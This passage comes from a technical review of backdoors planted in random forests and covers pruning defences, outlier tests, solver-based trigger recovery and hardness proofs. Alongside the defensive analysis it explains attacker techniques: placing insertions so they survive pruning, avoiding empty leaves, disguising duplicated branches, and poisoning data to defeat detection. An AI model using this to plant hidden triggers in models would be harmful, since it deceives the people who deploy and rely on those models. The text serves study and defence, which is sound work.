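1. Pick a node and replace the whole branch below it with a leaf that holds the most common label there.
2. Measure the tree's accuracy on the validation set.
3. Keep the change if accuracy has not fallen, and restore the branch if it has.
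4. Repeat for the other nodes.

A branch that exists only for triggered inputs contributes nothing to accuracy on clean data, so one might expect pruning to remove it. Huang and colleagues tested this on their six datasets, with three parts of the data for training, one for validation and one for testing. After pruning, the results were:

| Dataset | Success on triggered inputs: retrained, edited | Clean accuracy: retrained, edited |
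|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.956, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Breast cancer | 0.991, 1.000 | 0.974, 0.982 |
| Cod-RNA | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.948, 1.000 | 0.963, 0.963 |
| Sensorless | 0.886, 1.000 | 0.992, 0.990 |
| Microsoft malware | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.716, 0.715 |

After pruning, the edited forests still gave the target label to every triggered input, and the retrained ones to at least 88.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that pruning does not reduce success on triggered inputs. That is too strong for the retrained forests, which all reached 100% without pruning in the main experiment, but a success rate of 88.6% is still high enough to be useful to an attacker.

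Edited forests resist pruning when the planter inserts the new tests above a branch that classifies many clean inputs correctly. Pruning can replace a branch with a leaf, but it cannot remove a test and keep the branch below it, so removing the new tests would also remove that branch and lower accuracy. If the planter inserts the tests directly above a leaf, pruning can restore the original leaf without lowering accuracy, which removes the planted rule from that path.

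The perfect scores imply that very few insertions disappeared. Suppose 90% of the trees without a forced vote label a triggered digit correctly, and the rest spread their votes evenly over the other labels. With 101 of 200 trees forced, the target label wins by about 13 votes. If pruning removes the insertion on that image's path in seven of the 101 trees, the correct label wins again.

This is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which can place its tests directly above a leaf and must do so on the Iris tree. Both this and the small number of edits per tree suggest that the experimental code placed the tests higher.

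Cod-RNA forests had a clean accuracy of 0.961 in the main experiment and 1.000 in this one, an improvement far too large to attribute to pruning with any confidence. This experiment divided the data differently, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

### Leaves that clean data do not reach

Another kind of pruning removes leaves that clean data rarely use. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* tested three versions on random forests with a backdoor planted through the training data:

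- Remove the least used leaves first.
- Do the same, but remove only leaves labelled "harmless", because an attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as harmless.
- Do the same, but use depth to choose between equally used leaves, because a simple trigger should take fewer tests to recognise than ordinary traffic.

On one dataset, UNSW-NB15, the third version reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. Accuracy on clean data stayed well above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed. The method still worked with only 1% of the original validation set, so the researchers recommend always supplying some validation data with a forest.

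On the other dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, about 30% of triggered attacks still passed as harmless. The researchers attribute this to some ordinary connections in that dataset that also have a varying time to live, so clean and triggered traffic share some leaves. Restricting removal to "harmless" leaves helped a lot on the first dataset but not on the second. Considering depth removed the backdoor considerably earlier in the process.

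These forests had learned the backdoor from data, and nobody has reported the same test on edited forests. It should probably work there too, because the inserted leaf lies behind two conditions that admit only a narrow range of values, so few or no clean records reach it. If pruning removes that leaf and sends its inputs to the neighbouring branch, they continue down the tree as they did before the edit.

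The same reasoning suggests a way to detect an edit without changing the forest. A tester can run all the clean training records through every tree and count how many reach each leaf. Ordinary training creates a leaf only if some record reaches it, so an unedited forest should have no empty leaves. An edited MNIST forest has about 3.2 insertions in each of 101 trees, which add more than 300 leaves. If the trigger values are rare, most of these new leaves will be empty.

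An empty leaf is strong evidence of a backdoor only if the recipient has the exact training data. With other clean data, ordinary rare leaves can also be empty. Each MNIST tree has more than 2,400 leaves, so 10,000 new images would average at most about four per leaf, and many ordinary leaves would receive none. The attacker can also avoid leaving an empty leaf by widening the range until it includes at least one clean record with the target label, but this risks misclassifying more ordinary inputs.

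An insertion above a whole branch should also leave either two identical copies of that branch or two links to a single copy, and a recipient can look for these without any data. Ordinary training builds neighbouring branches from different records, so it would hardly ever produce identical branches with many tests. An attacker expecting this search could disguise the copies, for example by shifting some thresholds slightly. Neither check has been tested experimentally.

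### Looking for unusual inputs

A defender can also examine the inputs that arrive while the forest is in use. Huang and colleagues adapted two such tests from work on neural networks.

The first test looks for low agreement among the trees. If $y_M$ is the label that wins the vote on an input $x$, the loss is the share of trees that voted for something else:

$$loss(M, x) = \frac{\text{number of trees with } T_i(x) \neq y_M}{n}$$

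The defender computes the average loss on a clean test set $D_{test}$ and flags a new input $\tilde{x}$ if its loss exceeds the average by at least a chosen tolerance $\epsilon_1$:

$$loss(M, \tilde{x}) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{test}}[loss(M, x)] \ge \epsilon_1$$

This test relies on the planter editing no more trees than necessary. In the earlier example with 101 edited trees out of 200, the trigger turned a clear vote of 190 to 10 into a narrow one of 106 to 94, so the loss rose from 0.05 to 0.47. The test is weaker for inputs on which the trees were already closely divided, as in the close case, where the loss fell from 0.45 to 0.27.

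The second test looks for an unfamiliar joint path. It compares the new input's joint path $\sigma_M(\tilde{x})$ with those of all clean training records to which the forest gives the same label, and takes the closest match:

$$AS(M, \tilde{x}, D_{train}) = \max_{\substack{x \in D_{train} \\ M(x) = M(\tilde{x})}} S\big(\sigma_M(\tilde{x}), \sigma_M(x)\big)$$

The similarity $S$ is the share of trees in which the two inputs follow the same path. The defender flags the input if $AS$ is at or below a tolerance $\epsilon_2$. The test is meant to catch a triggered "3" that gets the label 8 through different paths from a genuine "8". In an edited forest, if no training record labelled 8 reaches the inserted leaves, a triggered image cannot follow the same path as any of those records in the 101 edited trees, so its similarity to each is at most 99/200, or 0.495.

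A planter could defeat the agreement test by editing all 200 trees so that they vote unanimously on triggered inputs. But these inputs would then reach inserted leaves in every tree, so their similarity would fall to zero. A planter therefore has fewer ways to evade both tests than to evade either one alone.

Huang and colleagues measured detection with ROC curves, which plot the share of triggered inputs that a test flags against the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake, at every possible tolerance. The area under the curve is the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They report very high areas for both tests.

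A test with a high area under the ROC curve can still raise many false alarms when triggered inputs are rare. Suppose a test catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On a network with a million connections a day, ten of them triggered, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and catch about ten triggered connections. Huang and colleagues stress that an outlier need not be a triggered input, and they use the flagged inputs as a starting point for recovering the rule with a solver.

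The activation test also requires every tree's paths and a clean copy of the training data. Huang and colleagues consider it reasonable to require clean data because neither of their planting methods alters the customer's dataset. But the test fails if the attacker poisoned the dataset before the customer obtained it, because the data then contain triggered records with the target label. A new triggered input closely matches some of these records, so the test does not flag it. The agreement test needs only the votes, but poisoning can defeat it too, because all the trees train on poisoned data and may agree on the target label.

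### How stealthy the planted rules are

A planted rule that is hard to recover is not necessarily stealthy. Huang and colleagues conclude that their rules are stealthy mainly because recovery takes much more computation than planting, but they define stealth as the difficulty of telling the altered forest from the original, and their outlier tests detect triggered inputs very well. A defender who sees a stream of inputs with unfamiliar joint paths has good reason to withdraw the forest, even without knowing the rule.

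The experiments suggest that a recipient who only measures clean accuracy and applies reduced error pruning will probably miss the rule, but that one with the model file and clean training data has a good chance of noticing it once the attacker starts to use it. Until then, the outlier tests have no triggered inputs to find. An attacker who needs the backdoor only once may succeed before anyone reviews the alarm.

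How hard the rule is to detect also depends on how the attacker plants it. Editing the trees changes the file's hash and probably creates empty leaves and duplicate branches. If the attacker instead poisons a public dataset, the victim trains and signs the forest. Every leaf then has training records, and the activation test has no clean data to compare with.

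## Recovering an unknown rule with a solver

A defender who suspects that a forest contains a backdoor can try to recover the planted rule, which consists of the features in its condition, their values and the target label. Huang and colleagues describe two ways to do this with an SMT solver: an exact search of the whole forest, which is impractical for all but small models, and a faster search that starts from suspicious inputs.

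### The exact search

The exact search looks for a few features and values that force a label, whatever values the other features have. For a label $y$ and a size $k$, the solver has to find a set $G'$ of $k$ features, and a value $b_i$ for each of them, such that every input $x$ satisfies

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in G'} x_i \in [b_i - \epsilon,\; b_i + \epsilon]\Big) \Rightarrow M(x) = y$$

The defender fixes the small number $\epsilon$ in advance. It is $10^{-4}$ in the paper's Iris example, and the search cannot find a planted range narrower than $2\epsilon$. The search goes like this:

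1. Set $k$ to 1.
2. For each label in turn, ask the solver for $k$ features and values that force it.
3. If the solver finds some, stop and report them as the rule.
4. If it finds none for any label, raise $k$ by one and go back to step 2.

The implication has to hold for every input. Huang and colleagues include this requirement in their Iris example but omit it from their general formula. Without it, the solver could satisfy the formula with any input outside the ranges, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false.

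The solver also needs a formula for "the forest gives label $y$". Huang and colleagues list every joint path that ends in $y$ and connect their conditions with "or":

$$\Big(\bigvee_{\sigma \in \Sigma(M,y)} pre(\sigma)\Big) \Leftrightarrow y$$

Here $\Sigma(M,y)$ is the set of joint paths with label $y$. For a single tree, these are the tree's paths that end in $y$. The retrained Iris tree has only four that end in versicolor.

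### Why the formula grows exponentially

For a forest, the list contains combinations of paths, one path from each tree. If 21 trees each test only one yes-or-no feature, different for every tree, and vote "yes" when it is present, there are $2^{21}$ combinations, about two million, and half of them end in "yes".

Merging joint paths does not help enough. The forest outputs "yes" when at least 11 of the 21 features are present, so the shortest possible list has 352,716 entries, one for each choice of 11 features. With 101 such trees, the shortest list has about $2 \times 10^{29}$ entries. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues prove in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) that, in general, no translation from forests to such lists keeps their size polynomial.

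The exponential size comes from the list, though. The SAT formula for checking a known rule avoids such a list by describing each tree separately, and Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, do the same for an SMT solver, starting at the root of each tree. A node $v$ with the test $c$ becomes

$$enc(v) = \big(c \wedge enc(left)\big) \vee \big(\neg c \wedge enc(right)\big)$$

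and a leaf of tree $m$ becomes the statement $W_m = value$, where $W_m$ stands for the output of that tree. One more equation adds up the outputs. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have about $10^{18}$ combinations of leaves, but this formula mentions only 640 leaves.

For example, *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) takes a boosted model of how far the ground slides sideways in an earthquake and describes its 100 trees as a single formula with 2,380 leaf terms. A list of the model's joint paths could have up to about $10^{138}$ entries. According to the paper, the thresholds have to be rounded to 32 bits first, because XGBoost stores numbers with 32 bits and an SMT solver calculates exactly. Without this rounding, the formula and the model may disagree.

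Even with a compact formula, recovery is more awkward than the problems Devos and colleagues had in mind. They ask whether an input with certain properties exists, while the exact search needs a rule that holds for all inputs. A defender could alternate between two solvers, one that proposes a rule consistent with every counterexample found so far and one that looks for a new counterexample. Huang and colleagues don't consider this approach.

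### Ordinary rules that the search also finds

Even with an instant solver, the defender would face another problem, because forests obey many short rules that nobody planted. The retrained Iris tree classifies a flower as setosa exactly when its petal width is at most 0.65. The search therefore succeeds at size one, with a rule such as "if the petal width is 0.2, then setosa". The tree learned this rule from the data, and it is correct because setosas have narrow petals.

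The solver could also return a rule of the same size, "if the petal width is 0.7, then versicolor", which is the planted rule without its sepal width condition. If it tries setosa first, the search stops before reaching this rule.

In the edited Iris tree, the planted rule is harder to single out. The original tree labels every flower with a petal length of at most 2.6 as setosa. The edit broke that one-feature rule by adding an exception for petal widths around 0.7, and no other single feature forces a label. At size two, the solver can find the planted rule, but it can equally well find rules that reflect ordinary differences between the species, such as "if the petal length is 1.4 and the petal width is 0.2, then setosa" or "if the petal length is 6 and the petal width is 2, then virginica".

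The search succeeds on every forest, because fixing all the features always determines the label. Finding a rule is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, and even a short rule is weak evidence unless the defender knows how short the rules are in comparable clean forests.

A defender can count how many clean records meet the rule's condition. A third of the flowers in the Iris data are setosas, and all of them have a petal width below 0.65, while no flower has a petal width of 0.7. But clean trees also assign labels where there are no data. The original Iris tree obeys "if the petal length is 2.5, then setosa", although no flower in the data has a petal of that length. The threshold of 2.6 falls in the gap between the setosas and the other two species.

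### Starting from suspicious inputs

The practical method of Huang and colleagues avoids both the long list of joint paths and most of the learned rules by looking only at the joint paths of suspicious inputs. It works like this:

1. Run an outlier test on new inputs and keep the suspicious ones.
2. Record the joint path that each suspicious input takes through the forest.
3. Take clean records, for example from the training data, and have the solver look for ways to move them onto one of these joint paths by changing at most $m$ features.
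4. For each success, write down which features changed and their new values.
5. If the most frequent change makes up more than a chosen share of the successes, report it as the rule. Otherwise, raise $m$ by one and go back to step 3.

In step 3, the solver looks for an input $x'$ that satisfies

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_0 \le m \;\wedge\; \exists \sigma \in \Sigma'(M,y):\; x' \models pre(\sigma)$$

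where $x$ is the clean record, $\Sigma'(M,y)$ contains the suspicious joint paths with label $y$, and the first term counts the features in which $x'$ and $x$ differ. The idea behind step 5 is that a trigger is the same for every input. An unusual but innocent input might also be a few changes away from some clean record, but those changes would differ from case to case.

Step 3 works only if some clean record is very close to the suspicious input. In a forest of 200 trees with up to 20 tests on each path, a joint path can involve up to 4,000 tests. A picture of a 3 will rarely pass all the tests that a different picture of a 3 passes, even after three of its pixels change. The method therefore works best when the triggered inputs are altered copies of records that the defender has. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the triggered inputs in their experiment were such copies. If they were,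 the defender could have found the trigger without a solver, by comparing each suspicious input with its nearest training record.

### What the experiment recovered

For each of their six datasets, Huang and colleagues planted one rule by editing and by retraining. They then gave the method 50 normal and 50 triggered inputs, used the activation test to find the suspicious joint paths, and allowed at most three features to change. The table compares the conditions they planted with the ones they recovered. The last column shows how often inputs that met the condition recovered from the retrained forest got the target label:

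| Dataset | Planted condition | Recovered after editing | Recovered after retraining | Success of the rule recovered after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | sepal width 2.5, petal width 0.7 | the same | petal width 0.7 | 0.767 |
| Breast cancer | mean texture 15, area error 50, worst symmetry 0.3 | the same | area error 50.47 | 0.518 |
| Cod-RNA | feature 4 = 0.5, feature 7 = 0.6 | the same, plus feature 0 = 0.73 | the same, plus feature 0 = 0.73 | 1.000 |
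| MNIST | three pixels: 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 | the same | the same pixels: 0.12, 0.68, 0.43 | 1.000 |
| Sensorless | feature 2 = 0.7, feature 45 = 0.13 | the same | feature 2 = 0.70 | 0.866 |
| Microsoft malware | feature 2 = 2,978,096, feature 26 = 1,643,100 | the same, plus feature 3 = 97,830 | feature 2 = 1,857,502, feature 3 = 97,831, feature 26 = 993,128 | 1.000 |

All the rules recovered from edited forests scored 1.000. Four of the six conditions match the planted ones exactly, and the other two contain an extra feature. (For Sensorless, the paper gives the planted label as class 5 and the recovered label as class 2, without explaining the difference.)

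The score does not penalise extra features. If a rule holds, it still holds with another condition added, so an unnecessarily narrow rule also scores 1.000. The method allowed three changes, and both rules with an extra feature had only two planted features. A defender could remove the extra conditions by dropping each condition in turn and checking whether the rule still holds. This check is quick in an edited forest because the planted rule always has a majority certificate.

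Missing features matter more. The rule recovered from the retrained breast cancer forest has only one of the three planted features and succeeded on 51.8% of inputs. In the planting experiments, unaltered breast cancer forests gave the target label to 47.5% of triggered inputs on average, so the recovered rule is barely better than an arbitrary condition. The rules recovered on Iris and Sensorless also lack a feature, but their success rates are clearly above the corresponding averages of 36.4% and 9.2%.

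Retraining leaves room for such differences because the training algorithm chooses the thresholds. The rule recovered from the malware forest has values about 40% below the planted ones for both features and still succeeded every time, so the backdoor also works at values far from those planted. Huang and colleagues explain that a retrained model contains a range of valid rules, and the method finds one of them. A defender who filtered inputs for the recovered values would therefore miss the attacker's own trigger.

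The biggest limitation is that the defender already had triggered inputs, which made up half of the sample, so the activation test only had to pick them out. In real use, triggered inputs would be far rarer, and there would be none before the first attack. The experiment also doesn't include an unaltered forest, so it doesn't show how often the method reports a rule when nobody has planted one.

### How long recovery took

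Recovery took longer than planting in every case:

| Dataset | Edited forest: recovery in seconds | As a multiple of planting time | Retrained forest: recovery in seconds | As a multiple of planting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 19 | 346 | 5 | 45 |
| Breast cancer | 507 | 909 | 439 | 288 |
| Cod-RNA | 1,637 | 33 | 1,276 | 3.3 |
| MNIST | 31,251 | 17 | 23,144 | 1.5 |
| Sensorless | 1,803 | 10 | 1,741 | 1.7 |
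| Microsoft malware | 13,378 | 27 | 12,065 | 9.4 |

The multiples are only rough because they compare a single recovery with the average planting time over 20 random rules. Huang and colleagues see them as confirmation that recovery is fundamentally harder than planting, but the largest multiples are for the two smallest datasets, where planting takes about a second or less. If recovery time grew exponentially and planting time did not, one would expect the largest multiples for the largest models. On MNIST, the slowest recovery took 8.7 hours on an ordinary PC, and a defender with an important model could easily wait that long.

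Some of that time was probably avoidable. A joint path sets one permitted range for each feature. To check whether a clean record can reach it with three changes, a program only has to count the features whose values lie outside their ranges. With 100 suspicious joint paths, 60,000 training images and 784 pixels, this takes fewer than five billion comparisons, which a PC can do in minutes. The experiment therefore took hours more because it used an SMT solver for this step than because the step is hard.

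### Searching without triggered inputs

A defender without triggered inputs can start from clean ones and look for the smallest change that alters the label. Researchers developed solver methods for this problem to study evasion attacks and to explain predictions. None of the solver papers discussed here tests these methods on planted rules, but if a planted rule used three features, changing those three would be enough to alter the label of any input. If the solver found the same three features and values for many inputs, always with the same new label, they would be a good candidate for a trigger.

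The method of Kantchelian and colleagues can minimise the number of changed features directly. It describes the forest with linear equations and inequalities, using a variable $p_i$ for each distinct test and a variable $l_j$ for each leaf. For one feature with thresholds in increasing order, for one tree, and for the whole model, the main constraints are

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K, \qquad \sum_{j \in \text{tree}} l_j = 1, \qquad \sum_{j} v_j\, l_j \ge 0$$

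The first constraint keeps the tests on a feature consistent with each other. The second makes the input reach exactly one leaf in each tree. The third, in which $v_j$ is the number stored in leaf $j$, requires the total to favour the new label. Further constraints connect each leaf to the tests on its path. The program is at most a constant factor larger than the model. A MILP solver then minimises the number of changes.

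The researchers report acceptable running times for ordinary models that distinguish the digits 2 and 6. But the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine when they gave it a model of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 6, trained on millions of evasion examples to resist attack. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the ordinary boosted model also had 1,000 trees, though with a depth of only 4.

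Devos and colleagues found a similar effect with SMT. Their program first removes all branches that no input allowed by the question can reach. If the solver still runs out of time, the program splits the range of one feature in two and solves each half separately. They tested it on 250 MNIST digits, with nine wrong labels for each. For each digit and wrong label, the solver had to find a limited change to the digit that would make a boosted model of 50 trees confidently choose that label, or prove that none existed. It always finished, in 10 to 45 seconds.

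A model of only 30 trees, which predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, was harder for the solver. The solver had to find two people who differ only in sex and for whom the model confidently predicts opposite labels. When the required confidence was 80% or less, it found such pairs fairly easily, and above 85% it proved that there were none. Between those values, it did not finish within 20 minutes. Questions near the point where the answer changes from "yes" to "no" are often the hardest for a solver, so a defender cannot predict the running time from the size of the forest.

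Devos and colleagues also searched for a single word that would change a prediction drastically, without specifying the word or the rest of the input. Their model estimates how many views a YouTube video will get from the words in its title and description. For one invented title, adding "remix" raised the estimate from 200,000 views to 30 million. The word resembles a trigger, but nobody planted it, and the solver showed its effect on only one title.

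### Reusing earlier answers

Looking for a recurring change means solving thousands of similar problems. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (NeurIPS 2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues presented a way to reuse earlier answers. They noticed that evasion attacks on a given model keep changing the same features. On MNIST and on a dataset of spam websites, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

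The program first solves the problem for up to 500 inputs and records which features change most often. For the remaining inputs, it lets only those features change, so it can remove many branches. If this restricted search fails or takes too long, the program repeats the search with all features. On ten datasets with 10,000 inputs each, this made the search about four times faster on average and never missed an attack that the full search would find. Without the fallback, it was nine times faster but missed about 10%.

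The result also makes recurring changes weaker evidence of a backdoor, because changes to the same features recur in ordinary models too. A defender would also have to look for recurring values and a recurring label. The experiments allowed only small changes to each feature, while a trigger can change a few features by a large amount.

### The fastest methods of 2025 and 2026

The most extensive recent comparison of solvers comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, such as a loan approval. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) compares four kinds of solver on ten datasets, with a limit of 900 seconds per query. The paper's own method uses constraint programming, in which the solver keeps a list of possible values for each variable and deletes those that can no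 longer satisfy the constraints. The forest's thresholds divide each numerical feature into intervals, and the solver chooses among these intervals instead of handling exact values.

Constraint programming was the fastest overall. For forests that take a majority vote, MaxSAT usually won, because a vote count is easy to express in true/false variables. When the trees contributed probabilities instead of votes, MaxSAT lost its advantage because its formulas became much larger. The only SMT-based method was the fastest in just one of 3,380 comparisons, so SMT, which Huang and colleagues used, is probably a poor choice for speed.

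The following table gives typical times per query. The questions and computers differ, so only the two rows from Khouna and colleagues are directly comparable:

| Source | Method | Model | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devos and colleagues | SMT | 50 boosted trees, MNIST | 10 to 45 |
| Cascioli and colleagues | MILP, full search | 50 boosted trees, MNIST | 0.14 |
| Cascioli and colleagues | MILP, full search | forest of 25 trees, MNIST | 0.22 |
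| Cascioli and colleagues | Veritas, an approximate search | 50 boosted trees, MNIST | 0.005 |
| Cascioli and colleagues | Veritas, an approximate search | forest of 50 trees, MNIST | 0.02 |
| Khouna and colleagues | constraint programming | forests of 100 trees, ten datasets | 1.4 to 11.6 |
| Khouna and colleagues | MILP | forests of 100 trees, ten datasets | 5.8 to 61.9 |

The MILP rows also measure different things. Cascioli and colleagues minimise the largest change to any single feature, while Khouna and colleagues minimise the sum of all changes and include the time needed to build the formula. A defender may only need to know whether a change within a fixed limit exists, which *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes can be much easier than finding the smallest change.

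These forests are much smaller than the ones in the planting experiments. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, while the MNIST trees of Huang and colleagues have more than 2,400. Cascioli and colleagues had to reduce their forests to 25 trees because the MILP solver took extremely long to run, and it still exceeded a total limit of six hours on two of the ten datasets.

The methods in the table start from one particular input, except for the method of Devos and colleagues, which can also search freely for inputs. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool that covers the whole input space. The user names a set of features, and XCount estimates the number of regions where changing only those features can shift the model's output by more than a chosen amount. On 3,194 test problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, it was about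 ten times faster than general-purpose counting programs.

The features of a planted rule should stand out in such a count, because they can change the label almost everywhere. But the defender has to specify the features before counting, and MNIST has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to try one by one.

### Short rules around a single input

A defender with one triggered input can look for the shortest rule that covers it, which is the smallest set of its feature values that still forces its label. Audemard and colleagues used a solver to look for such rules for 250 inputs from each of 15 datasets, in forests with trees of depth at most 8. With a limit of 600 seconds per input, the solver succeeded for only ten inputs, all from the same dataset.

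They had more success with rules that have a majority certificate. Finding the shortest such rule is a MaxSAT problem. Its hard clauses, which must be true, ensure that a majority of trees obey the rule. Each feature also has a soft clause, which is true if the rule leaves that feature out, and the solver makes as many soft clauses true as it can. The solver finished within the time limit for a forest of 25 trees that predicts whether students find a job. For a forest with 85 trees and 5,000 features, it never finished, but after ten seconds it had already found rules considerably shorter than those from a standard method.

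Audemard and colleagues also give a much simpler method that needs no solver:

1. Start with a rule that contains all the feature values of the input.
2. Drop one feature and check, tree by tree, whether a majority of the trees still obey the rule.
3. If so, leave the feature out. If not, put it back.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

The resulting rule may be longer than necessary. In the orchid forest, for example, an orchid with all four features gets a rule with three conditions, although two are enough. The rule can also depend on the order of the features, so the researchers tried 50 random orders and kept the shortest rule.

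On an edited forest, this simple method should often recover the planted rule exactly. In the earlier forest of 200 trees, the features A, B and C are planted in 34, 34 and 33 trees, and the example here is a triggered input for which only 5% of the original trees would have chosen the target label. As long as the rule keeps A, B and C, the 101 edited trees vote for the target label whatever values the other features take, so the method can drop all the others. Without A, at most about 74 trees would be certain to vote for that label, which is too few for a majority, so the method keeps A, and it keeps B and C for the same reason. The order in which it tries the features doesn't matter here, but it does when the original vote was close, because the method may then drop a planted feature early on.

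For an MNIST forest, this would take roughly a billion simple steps per input, or minutes at most, compared with 8.7 hours for the recovery experiment. It needs the model file and one triggered input, but no training data or prior knowledge of which features matter. A defender could run it on every suspicious input and look for unusually short rules. However, some clean inputs would also produce short rules, as a setosa does in the Iris tree, and the planted rule in a retrained forest may have no majority certificate.

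## How hard recovery is in theory

Huang and colleagues conclude that attackers have a built-in advantage over defenders, because planting a rule takes polynomial time and recovering it is NP-complete. Planting does take polynomial time when the attacker edits the trees. The claim about recovery relies on one theorem, which is false as worded unless P equals NP. A corrected version is true, but it describes an evasion problem with no planted rule. Other recovery tasks range from solvable in polynomial time to probably harder than NP-complete, depending on what the defender has and how many features the rule may use.

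### The theorem and its proof

Huang and colleagues state that a decision problem behind one step of the practical recovery method is NP-complete. In that step, a solver tries to move clean records onto suspicious joint paths. Given a set of training records, a set of suspicious joint paths that end in label $y$ and a fixed number $m$, the problem is to decide whether changing at most $m$ features can put some record on one of these paths.

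It belongs to NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed change by running the changed record through the forest. To prove hardness, they translate a 3-SAT formula with $n$ clauses into the same forest of $2n-1$ trees that makes it hard to check a known rule: one tree for each clause and $n-1$ trees that always vote 0, so that label 1 wins only if every clause is true. (The paper gives the total as $2n$. With one more tree that always votes 0, even a satisfying choice of values would only produce a tie.)

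Take the formula

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_2 \vee x_3) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_4) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee \neg x_4)$$

The tree for its first clause tests $x_1$ and votes 1 if it is true. If not, the tree tests $x_2$ and votes 1 if it is false. If $x_2$ is true, the tree tests $x_3$ and votes 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The other two clauses give similar trees, B and C, and two trees that always vote 0 bring the total to five. The table shows how the forest classifies a starting record and four changed versions of it, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

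| $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | Features changed | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Votes for label 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 |

To finish the translation, Huang and colleagues treat every joint path with label 1 as suspicious and use arbitrary choices of values as the training records. They set $m$, the limit on changes, to the number of variables, so a record can change in every feature. Moving a record onto a suspicious path then means finding values that make all the clauses true, so a fast method for the first problem would also solve the second quickly.

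### An earlier proof for boosted trees

Kantchelian and colleagues had already used 3-SAT to prove a similar result for models that add up numbers. They also turn each clause into a tree, but they need no trees with constant output. In a formula with $n$ clauses, the leaf that an input reaches when the clause is false holds $-n$, and the other leaves hold 1. If all the clauses are true, the sum is $n$. If even one is false, the sum is at most

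$$-n + (n-1) = -1$$

For the three-clause formula above, a satisfying input gets a total of 3, and an input that makes one clause false gets $-3 + 1 + 1 = -1$. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gets a positive total. This makes it NP-complete to decide whether the model ever outputs a particular label, even without requiring the input to be close to a given record.

Huang and colleagues argue that their theorem is different because recovery is more constrained. An evasion attack only needs a different label, while their changed record must stay within $m$ changes and follow one of the suspicious paths. But one of the four distances that Kantchelian and colleagues minimise is the number of changed features, so their evasion problem also covers the limit on changes. In the reduction for the recovery theorem, every path with the target label is suspicious, so requiring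 a suspicious path adds nothing to requiring that label.

### Two corrections to the theorem

With a short list of suspicious paths, the extra constraint makes the problem easier. For each record and each listed path, a program only has to count the features whose values lie outside the path's ranges. That takes

$$|\text{paths}| \times |\text{records}| \times |\text{features}|$$

comparisons, which is polynomial in the size of the lists.

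In the three-clause example, each clause tree has three paths that end in 1, so there are $3^3 = 27$ combinations to consider. All but five have contradictory conditions. From the starting record (0, 1, 0, 0), the distances to the remaining five are:

| Joint path with label 1 | Features to change |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ false, $x_2$ false | $x_2$ |
| $x_1$ false, $x_2$ true, $x_3$ true | $x_3$ |
| $x_1$ true, $x_2$ true, $x_3$ false | $x_1$ |
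| $x_1$ true, $x_2$ true, $x_3$ true, $x_4$ false | $x_1$, $x_3$ |
| $x_1$ true, $x_2$ false, $x_3$ false, $x_4$ true | $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ |

The solution is obvious once someone has written down this list, but writing it is hard. A formula with 50 clauses has $3^{50}$ combinations, about $7 \times 10^{23}$, and finding one without a contradiction solves the formula. A reduction has to run in polynomial time, so it cannot produce such a list. The input in the theorem therefore has to be the forest itself, with the suspicious paths defined only by their label.

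The practical recovery method works with such a list, which had at most 100 paths in the experiments, so the hours its solver took are not evidence of NP-hardness.

The other correction concerns $m$. If it really is fixed, a program can try every possible change. The exact value of a feature does not matter, only the interval between two neighbouring thresholds in which it falls. With $d$ features and at most $K$ intervals for each, the number of candidates with exactly $m$ chosen features is

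$$\binom{d}{m} K^m$$

For any fixed $m$, this is polynomial in $d$ and $K$. It can still be very large. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 50 intervals per pixel and $m = 3$, the program would have to try

$$\binom{784}{3} \times 50^3 \approx 80{,}000{,}000 \times 125{,}000 \approx 10^{13}$$

candidates, or about 10 trillion, for each starting record. A computer that could run a million inputs per second through the forest would need almost four months. The theorem assumes a fixed $m$, but its proof lets $m$ grow with the number of variables in the formula, and without that growth it would not work.

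The corrected theorem is that, given a forest, a record, a label and a limit $m$ that may be as large as the number of features, it is NP-complete to decide whether at most $m$ changes to the record can make the forest assign it that label. This is the evasion problem rather than backdoor recovery, because the forests constructed in the proof contain no planted rule and an answer for one record does not establish whether the same change would work on others.

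### The exact task and the second level

The exact search that Huang and colleagues describe comes closer to what a defender wants. It looks for a rule that forces a label whatever values the other features have:

$$\exists\, \kappa \text{ with at most } k \text{ features} \;\; \forall x: \; x \models pre(\kappa) \Rightarrow M(x) = y$$

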